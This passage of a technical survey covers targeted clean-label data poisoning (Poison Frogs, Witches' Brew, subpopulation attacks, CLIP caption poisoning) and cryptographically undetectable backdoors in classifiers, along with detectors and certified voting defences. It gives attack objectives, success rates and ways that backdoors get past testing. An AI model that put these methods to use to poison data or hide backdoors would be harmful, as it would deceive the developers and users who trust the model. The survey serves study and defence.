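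Even when testers examine the quantized model, they still face the usual difficulties of finding a backdoor. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker can add other goals to the same training method, so a backdoor could require both quantization and a particular source class. Scanning the quantized model would then run into the problems that class-specific triggers cause.

Some attacks that compression activates don't use a trigger. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues made ResNet18 misclassify every CIFAR-10 test picture from one class after 8-bit quantization, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 92.4%. Counting the quantized model's mistakes class by class would reveal this attack. In another experiment, they chose ten pictures and, for each, trained a separate model to mislabel it after quantization. At 8 bits, the attack worked on all ten pictures with VGG16, nine with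 ResNet18 and one with MobileNetV2, without lowering clean accuracy. Even testing the quantized model in which the attack is active would not reveal it unless the test set included the chosen picture.

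## Poisoned training data aimed at one image or one group

Hong and colleagues needed full control of training to make a network mislabel one chosen picture. An attacker can get the same result by changing a small share of the training images, even if all their labels are correct. The condition $C(x,s)$ then equals 1 only when $x$ is the chosen picture. In a related attack, it equals 1 when $x$ belongs to a chosen group, such as one kind of car. Nobody adds anything to the picture when the model is in use, so the attack has no trigger.

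### Poison Frogs: a dog with the features of a fish

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started with a common shortcut called transfer learning. A developer takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes all its layers except the last, and retrains the last layer for a new task. The frozen layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. The attacker picks the image $x_c$ that the model should get wrong and an ordinary image $b$ from the target class, then looks for a poison image

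$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|h(x)-h(x_c)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the features of $p$ towards those of the chosen image, and the second keeps the pixels of $p$ close to those of $b$. If the chosen image shows a fish and $b$ shows a dog, a person sees a dog in $p$ and labels it "dog", but the frozen layers give $p$ nearly the same features as the chosen fish image.

The retrained layer has to classify $p$ as a dog. Suppose it calculates $\text{score}(x)=w\cdot h(x)+a$, and a positive score means "dog". Then

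$$\text{score}(x_c)\ge\text{score}(p)-\|w\|\,\|h(x_c)-h(p)\|$$

If $p$ scores 5, $w$ has length 1 and the two lists of features are 3 apart, the fish scores at least 2, so the network labels it "dog" too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a network that tells dogs from fish, with a different chosen image each time and a single poisoned picture among 1,801 training pictures. It worked every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. The small training set partly explains the perfect success rate. The network's last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

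The attack is much harder when the developer retrains every layer. A single poison failed in this case because the early layers changed until the poison had the features of an ordinary picture from its own class. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisons made from different pictures and blended a faint copy of the chosen image into each, at 30% opacity. On a small network for CIFAR-10, this made the network label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks on pictures of aeroplanes worked 53% of the time when the pictures were chosen at random, and 70% of the time for the 50 pictures that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

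### Witches' Brew: poisons that steer training

*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that needed less computation and worked more often. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe, and can slightly alter a few of the training images before a person checks and labels them.

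If the attacker could add a picture of the bag labelled "safe" to the training set, the network would simply learn it. The attack imitates the effect of that picture without including it. At each training step, the network calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase its loss most quickly, and moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_c$ be the gradient that the chosen image would produce with the false label, and let $g_p$ be the combined gradient of the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker alters the poisons to minimise

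$$1-\frac{g_c\cdot g_p}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero if the two gradients point the same way. A training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisons then changes the loss for the chosen image, with the false label, by about $-\alpha\,g_c\cdot g_p$.

Even weak alignment can be enough. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the gradients have lengths 5 and 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, each step lowers the loss by about 0.02. With no opposing effect, 200 steps would lower it from 4.6 to 0.6, which raises the probability of the attacker's answer from 1% to about 55%. In a real training run, the other pictures do have an opposing effect. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training and found that it stayed positive with the poisons but turned negative without them.

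They compared this objective with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, altering 500 training images (1% of the set) by at most 16 out of 255 per pixel value. They used each method to attack ten randomly chosen images and trained eight new ResNet-18 networks for each.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% |
| Poison Frogs objective | 1.25% |

The last figure represents one success in 80 runs. Unlike Poison Frogs, gradient matching accounts for every layer of the network, so it doesn't rely on features that change during training.

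The attacker also has to allow for the random shifts, crops and flips that developers routinely apply to training pictures. These changes cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker ignored them, but the rate was 91.25% when the attacker applied similar changes while designing the poisons.

On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, the attack worked 80% of the time while altering only 0.05% of them and changing no pixel value by more than 8. Making the poisons took less than four hours on graphics processors, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was the trained model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them. All five runs used the same chosen image,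 so this is a small demonstration.

### When one group loses accuracy

An attacker may want to affect pictures that don't exist yet, such as every future photograph of a certain kind of car. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that lower accuracy for one group and leave it nearly unchanged for everyone else. If the group makes up a share $q$ of the test set and loses $d$ points, while the other pictures lose $c$ points, overall accuracy falls by

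$$qd+(1-q)c$$

If an attack lowers accuracy by 40 points on a group that makes up 0.5% of the test set, and has no effect on other pictures, overall accuracy falls by $0.005\times40=0.2$ points. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the group has 50, and the attack adds 20 mistakes. At 90% accuracy, chance alone makes overall accuracy vary by about 0.3 points between test sets of this size, so the drop would not stand out.

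Breaking accuracy down by class doesn't help much either. If there are ten equally large classes and the group lies within one of them, accuracy on that class falls by only 2 points. A tester who measured accuracy on the group itself would see it fall from, say, 90% to 50%, but would first need to know which group to measure.

The attacker can define the group by a visible attribute, such as a car's colour, or let an algorithm find one. For the second method, Jagielski and colleagues trained their own network on data similar to the victim's, then ran k-means on the features from its last hidden layer to divide the pictures into 100 groups. They added pictures from one group to the victim's training set, all with the same false label. The results below are for attacks that added about as many pictures as the group already had.

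| Task and network | Points lost by worst-hit group | Average for five worst-hit groups | Points lost by other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 34.8 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces, last layer retrained | 22.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Gender from faces, all layers retrained | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |

The researchers report that 126 pictures, in a training set of about 25,000, caused the 74-point loss. The attack also lowered accuracy outside the targeted group. If each group on CIFAR-10 is 1% of the pictures, the VGG-16 figures imply an overall loss of about $0.6+1.3=1.9$ points, with the 1.3 coming from pictures outside the group. A developer who knew exactly what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

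The attacker also has to know something about the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues used ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16 to find the groups, the damage to VGG-16 fell to about 16 points. These poisons have false labels, so a careful check of the labels could expose them, but it could not expose the poisons in Poison Frogs or Witches' Brew.

Automatic filters did badly. On the face task, activation clustering found every poisoned example but also removed a quarter of the training set, and the group still lost 18.8 points instead of 22.2. Jagielski and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such failures. Suppose a learning algorithm labels each group using only that group's examples. If the training set has $n$ examples in $k$ groups, the smallest group has at most $n/k$. An attacker can add the same number with the opposite label, which leaves the algorithm no basis for distinguishing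 the genuine half. Real networks don't follow this model exactly, and the argument doesn't apply if a person checks the labels or measures accuracy on a trusted set of pictures sorted by group.

In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) add pictures of something that belongs to none of the model's classes to the training data and label them as one of those classes. The network learns the new thing as a variety of the target class, so a "foe" could be classified as a "friend". An ordinary test set contains no pictures of the unknown class, so it can't measure the attack. The researchers also propose a detector that doesn't need the training data.

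### How this differs from a backdoor

| | Simple backdoor | Poison for one image | Poison for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the training data | Pictures with the trigger, usually falsely labelled | Slightly altered pictures, correctly labelled | Pictures of the group, falsely labelled |
| What the attacker must choose in advance | The trigger | The exact picture | A way to recognise the group |
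| What the attacker does later | Adds the trigger to a picture | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pictures affected | Any picture with the trigger | The chosen one | New pictures of the group too |

A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can decide later which pictures to put the trigger on, but targeted poisoning is more useful when the attacker can't alter the picture. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where strange glasses worn as a trigger would attract attention.

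Trigger inversion does not detect this kind of poisoning because it searches for a change that would move many pictures to one class, while the poisoned model misclassifies an unchanged picture. The most direct evidence is in the training data. TrojAI's detectors did not have access to that data, so the programme's results provide little evidence about how well poisoned pictures can be found.

### The objection that realistic training weakens poisoning

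Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, suspected that many attacks worked only because researchers had tested them under favourable conditions. They first reproduced the original results, then changed the conditions. The table shows the results for feature collision, the method from *Poison Frogs*. Each of the three middle rows gives the result of changing one aspect of the original test.

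| Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original test | 92% |
| Standard training method, with random crops and flips | 51% |
| Victim's network has a design the attacker doesn't know | Below 20% |
| Chosen image flipped left to right | 7% |
| Common benchmark, network trained from scratch | 1.3% |

The 7% figure is a particular problem for attacks on physical objects, because mirroring changes an image much less than a new camera angle or different light does. A poison made for one photograph of a bag may well fail when the scanner takes another. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat, so their benchmark allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8.

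Witches' Brew did better on this benchmark, with a 26% success rate on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. These rates are far below the 90% in its main test, but still high enough to worry a developer. Part of the gap comes from testing poisons on network designs that weren't used to make them, and an attacker can narrow it by using several designs. In Geiping and colleagues' run of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, poisons made with a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on that design and 8% on VGG11. Poisons made with a mixture of three designs worked 49% of the time on ResNet-18 and 35% on VGG11.

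In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the average success rate is misleading in another way. They used gradient matching to attack 100 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, trying to make the classifier mislabel each picture as each of the nine other classes. They ran eight trials for each combination of picture and target class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few combinations were near it. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of combinations, and in less than 40% of trials for 17.44%.

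A defender can estimate which pictures are vulnerable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data from 100 random starting points and checked their predictions after each of 40 rounds of training. Pictures that the networks usually classified correctly were harder to poison. For some target classes, the attack's success rate was 47.28% on these pictures, compared with 93.83% on those the networks often misclassified. A second measure, which needs only the finished weights of a clean model, is the size of the smallest single training step that would change the picture's predicted label to the attacker's. Comparing this size across labels also shows which wrong label is easiest to produce.

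These tests assumed an attacker who knows the training set, the network's design and how the victim trains it. Such an attacker can choose an easy picture if any picture will do, but may face a harder task if one particular bag has to get past the classifier.

### Large and pre-trained models

Developers now often build classifiers on large pre-trained vision models. If they freeze such a model and train only a last layer, they create the conditions in which Poison Frogs did best, and the attacker can download the same public model. On the benchmark's version of this task for CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded only 22% of the time. Bullseye Polytope, a later method that surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker used the same pre-trained network as the developer, but only 8.5% of the time with a different one.

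Attackers can also poison pre-training data. CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match pictures with text, was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes a targeted attack in which the attacker adds pairs whose captions fit the wrong class, so that CLIP misclassifies one particular picture. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) generates poisoned captions for such attacks and reports a success rate of 95.83% in its best case. A caption that doesn't fit its picture is a kind of false label, so a check for mismatches could in principle catch it.

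Attackers can tamper with these datasets despite their size. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could have used expired web domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. It's hard to say how the older attacks would scale to this size, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found no consistent trend when they enlarged the dataset and kept the poisoned share at 1%.

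### Finding the poisons

Visual inspection catches few clean-label poisons. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. Their own detector starts from a small set of pictures that an expert has confirmed as either clean or poisoned. For a new picture $i$, it estimates the probability of poisoning as

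$$\hat y_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar the features of pictures $i$ and $j$ are, $g_j$ is 1 if picture $j$ is a confirmed poison and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. If a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to a confirmed poison and 0.5 to a clean picture, and $\tau$ is 5, the estimate is about 0.88.

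On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons made by feature collision, Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching. It reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the training data. SAGE did much better than older filters, but the defender has to find the first few poisons some other way. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned and an inspector spots 14% of the poisons, the inspector would have to check about 700 pictures to find one. A slower forensic check that never missed a poison would still have to examine about 100 pictures.

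### Voting among models trained on separate data

Another approach limits how much any one training picture can influence the result, so the defender doesn't have to find the poisons. Differential privacy does this by adding noise during training. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of Witches' Brew below 15% only when it also reduced clean accuracy by more than 20 points.

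In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a vote among models to obtain an exact guarantee against poisoning. They divide the training pictures into $k$ separate parts, train one model on each part, and output the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part based only on its own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an inserted picture never moves another and can change only one model.

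Suppose that 50 models vote on a picture, with 33 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 5 for other classes. The winner leads by 21. At worst, each inserted image makes one model switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two. After ten insertions the count is 23 to 22, and "stop sign" still wins. An eleventh could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe from

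$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, subtract one from the lead first.) Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different part. A lead of 21 therefore protects against ten new poisons but only five altered pictures.

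The guarantee also covers removing pictures, which helps a defender who has only the possibly poisoned data. If models trained on that data give an answer a lead of 21 votes, removing any ten pictures would leave the answer the same, so ten or fewer inserted poisons can't have decided it. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's method or which picture the attacker targeted.

The drawback is that each model trains on much less data. In the following results, the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

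| Dataset | Number of models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

With 50 models, each trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the vote is right only 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for a single ordinary network. Using more models raises the largest possible lead, but on CIFAR-10 it also made the models so inaccurate that the typical lead protected against fewer changes. The nine changes are also far fewer than the 500 pictures that Witches' Brew altered. The vote might still resist an attack of that size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

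The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.02% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. It wouldn't cover the group attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which inserts new pictures.

Later work has improved the guarantee without removing its drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each part of the data in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the individual models learn from as little data as possible. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles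 against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that a single false label is always enough to change a model's vote. It examines each model to find how many false labels it can withstand, which gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote.

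## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting among separately trained models gives a defender a guarantee that holds whatever poisoning method the attacker uses. Cryptography can similarly guarantee an attacker that a backdoor will get past every test that finishes in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

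*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a backdoor that no efficient test can find, and showed how to build some. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy, but it may have no practical way to find out whether such a change exists.

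### A guessing game

The definition imagines a referee who flips a coin and hands a tester either a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester examines the model and guesses which it is. If $b$ is the result of the coin flip and $b'$ is the guess, the tester's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\big|2\Pr(b'=b)-1\big|=\big|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\big|$$

Here TPR is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and FPR is the share of clean models that it flags. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and random guessing has an advantage of 0. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones is correct 55% of the time, so its advantage is 0.1.

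A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n=200$, $n^3$ is 8 million, while $2^n$, which grows too fast to be efficient, has 61 digits. A tester with unlimited time could often find the backdoor by trying every possibility, so the model may well contain evidence of tampering that takes too long to find.

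The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, and a white-box version, in which the tester sees every weight. Both terms describe the tester's access here, and the attacker controls the training in both versions.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures. A signer can sign any message with a private key, and publishes a second key that lets anyone check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

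The attacker treats each picture as three parts: $w$, which is most of the picture, one bit $y$ that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

$$f_A(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the class encoded by }y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ f(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The condition $C$ therefore equals 1 only when the picture contains a valid signature of its own content. An attacker could hide the signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a 2,048-bit signature would use 1.4% of them and change each by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

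A tester who found a picture on which $f_A$ and $f$ disagree would have forged a signature. Trigger inversion therefore fails even if the tester has the weights, because they contain the key for checking signatures but not the key for signing. The trigger is also different for each picture, so someone who intercepts an attacked picture can submit it again but can't use it to attack another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A backdoor triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign lacks it, because anyone who notices the square can copy it.

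The construction works on any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) has since adapted the construction to image classifiers.

This backdoor requires the classifier to contain a signature checker, which someone who examines the weights may recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the checker can be a four-layer network, but did not prove that it would look like a product of ordinary training. Resizing the image or saving it as a JPEG would also destroy a signature stored in the lowest-order bits, although they suggest that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor less fragile.

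*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to conceal how it computes its answers without changing them, to hide the backdoor's mechanism from white-box testers. The paper proves that the resulting backdoors are white-box undetectable and non-replicable if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist.

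The proof applies only if honest trainers also obfuscate their models, since otherwise the obfuscation would look suspicious. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

### Networks with random features

Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable backdoors without obfuscation, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In one such network, the score for an input $x$ is

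$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

and its sign decides between two classes. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws each $g_i$ so that it looks normal but $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5, for a secret key $k$. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

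$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

All the terms change sign, so the classifier switches to the other class. Telling these numbers apart from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards rely on such problems.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A trainer could therefore prove that they ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model.

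The result is also an obstacle to certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced such classifiers. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input would have an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the backdoored classifier from a robust one.

This backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its attacked version reveals $k$. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that an owner who logs inputs might notice the same offset recurring.

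Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries, for a classifier with 64 input values. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one, and six standard statistical checks found no difference between them. The key changed 86.9% of the predictions, or more than 99% after the researchers corrected one setting. They warn that the experiment provides no evidence about security at this size. Problems that are hard in general, such as factoring, can be easy when the numbers are small.

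A random key also changed 49% of the predictions, so this classifier's predictions were easy to change without knowing the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues make a related criticism of the cosine construction, writing that an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

### Sparse PCA

For networks that use ReLU instead of the cosine, Goldwasser and colleagues relied on a different problem, sparse PCA. (PCA, or principal component analysis, looks for the directions in which data varies most.) The tester receives $t$ lists of $d$ numbers, $y_1,\dots,y_t$, and has to choose between two hypotheses:

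$$H_0:\;y_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad H_1:\;y_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d+\theta vv^T)$$

Under $H_0$, the numbers are independent random noise with variance 1. Under $H_1$, the noise has a larger variance, $1+\theta$, along one hidden direction $v$. This direction is sparse, meaning only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero.

Anyone who knew $v$ could measure the variance along it and usually answer at once. Without $v$, a tester could try every possible set of non-zero entries, but there are more than $10^{38}$ ways to choose 22 entries out of 512. If $\theta$ is large, a quick calculation of the direction with the most variance finds $v$ anyway. The problem is thought to be hard only when $\theta$ is small compared with

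$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this matches the upper end of the standard hard range given in *Can Metadata Fix the Gauge?* (2026).

In the backdoored ReLU network, the lists $y_j$ are the random weights of the hidden layer. Changing the input along $v$ makes the signals entering that layer vary more, which lets the attacker raise the output.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains that the evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another conjecture, called the planted clique conjecture. Suppose any two of $n$ people know each other with probability one half, except that a hidden group of $k$ people all know one another. The conjecture holds that no efficient method can detect the group when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), no one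 has found such a method despite decades of effort, and several broad families of algorithms are known to fail.

### From random weights to pre-trained networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the white-box guarantee from networks with one random layer, which few people deploy, to pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main types of image classifier.

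The researchers first had to decide what to compare a backdoored model with. Honest weights in a random-feature network follow a known distribution, but the weights of a pre-trained network come from a long training run and follow no known formula. They therefore built a clean reference model by adding a little random noise to an honestly trained network.

Let $w_j$ be the original weights leading to one neuron in the network's last layers. The corresponding weights in the reference model and the backdoored model are

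$$w'_j=w_j+\eta_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_js$$

Here $\eta_j$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, $s$ is a hidden sparse direction, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes a picture's internal features along $s$, and the altered weights turn this push into a higher score for the target class.

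The reference model counts as clean because the noise is too weak to change its answers. If the top class leads by a margin $\gamma$ and the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/2$, the top class stays the same.

The proof shows that a good detector would solve sparse PCA. Suppose someone has such a detector and receives the lists $y_1,\dots,y_t$ from the sparse PCA problem. They multiply each list by $\tau$, add it to the original weights to get $w_j+\tau y_j$, and run the detector on the resulting model. This is exactly the clean reference model if the lists are pure noise, and the backdoored model if they contain a hidden direction with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The detector's output therefore solves the sparse PCA problem with the same advantage it has in detecting the backdoor.

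For a network with several altered layers, the proof changes one layer at a time and adds up the small advantages a test could gain at each step. The argument covers trigger inversion as well as weight analysis, since both are programs that take the model as input.

### What the experiments measured

Choudhary and colleagues attacked three types of network on three datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They did ten runs for each combination of network and dataset. The trigger changed each pixel value by at most 24 out of 255.

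| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
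| GTSRB, small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The paper summarises the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but its detailed results show losses of 0.2, 6.1 and 8.5 points. Some of the attack's success does not come from the backdoor. On SVHN, for example, the trigger also made the clean reference model for the small convolutional network output the target class 29% of the time, so it partly works as an ordinary adversarial example.

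Choudhary and colleagues then ran three trigger-inversion detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on 90 backdoored models and 90 clean reference models. Unlike Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE searches for a change to the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches for a change to either the features or the pixels. The counts below add up the results for all nine combinations of network and dataset.

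| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean reference models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12. The researchers calculated the advantage separately for each combination and took its absolute value, so a useless detector can score well above zero by chance when there are only ten models of each kind. This probably happened with Neural Cleanse, which scored 0.14 even though it flagged slightly more clean models than backdoored ones.

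UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, so it may have had a small real advantage. Its advantage reached 0.5 for ResNet-18 on SVHN and for the vision transformer on GTSRB.

These results are weak evidence that the backdoor is unusually well hidden. In most settings, FeatureRE flagged every model or none, so it was hardly working as a detector. The researchers report no comparison with ordinary backdoors under the same conditions, which would have shown whether the detectors could find any backdoors. They also didn't try weight analysis, such as the TrojAI methods or DFBScanner, even though the attack alters only the weights of the last layers.

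### Accuracy as a detector

Measuring clean accuracy may be the simplest test of these models. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points, so the hidden component causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the clean reference versions of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), and the backdoored versions averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If both distributions are roughly normal, a rule that flags every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and flag fewer than 1% of the clean ones. Its advantage would be about 0.94, far above any of the three detectors'.

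The rule requires the tester to know what accuracy to expect. The theorem covers a tester who has data like the model's training data and knows how the attack works, but a real buyer may know only the accuracy the seller claims. Choudhary and colleagues consider the losses moderate and note that the vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset. The vision transformer's 0.2-point loss on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the chance variation between two test sets of 10,000 pictures, so a buyer would be unlikely to notice it. An attacker could also try to recover lost accuracy with further training, but the proof wouldn't cover the retrained weights.

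### The size of the hidden component

The theorem applies in the limit as networks grow, so it doesn't rule out a successful test on a network of any particular size. The experiments also used a hidden component much larger than one would expect from the range where sparse PCA is hard.

For ResNet-18, the altered layer has $d=512$ inputs, the sparsity is $k=22$, and the attack changes ten sets of weights. The expression that marks the edge of the hard range is then

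$$22\sqrt{\frac{\log 512}{10}}\approx17$$

and $\theta$ should be well below it. From the ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report, $\theta$ was actually between about 9,200 and 25,600. It was also hundreds of times too large in the vision transformers.

They answer that $\theta/k$ shows no systematic increase with $d$ across the three types of network, which is compatible with the theorem's requirement for very large networks. This is a fair defence of the theorem, because constant factors don't matter in the limit, but it doesn't help much with a network that has 512 features. Comparing three different designs also gives much weaker evidence than testing one design at increasing widths.

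The large $\theta$ probably also explains the lost accuracy. A smaller hidden component would disturb clean pictures less and be harder to detect, but carry a weaker signal from the trigger to the target class. The experiments don't show whether an attack can stay within the hard range and still work at realistic sizes.

### Whether a noisy model is a fair comparison

Suppliers don't normally add random noise to a finished model before publishing it, so a repository could reject every model that shows signs of added noise. This would exclude the reference models along with the backdoored ones. Rejecting a reference model counts as a false alarm in the guessing game, but it would do the repository very little harm if honest suppliers never submit such models.

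Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must judge a model by its behavior. The reference model gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that accepts one must accept the other, however unusual the noise is. This is a reasonable definition of a clean model, but it means that the theorem rules out a detector that is correct about every possible model. A repository can manage with one that is correct about the models people actually upload.

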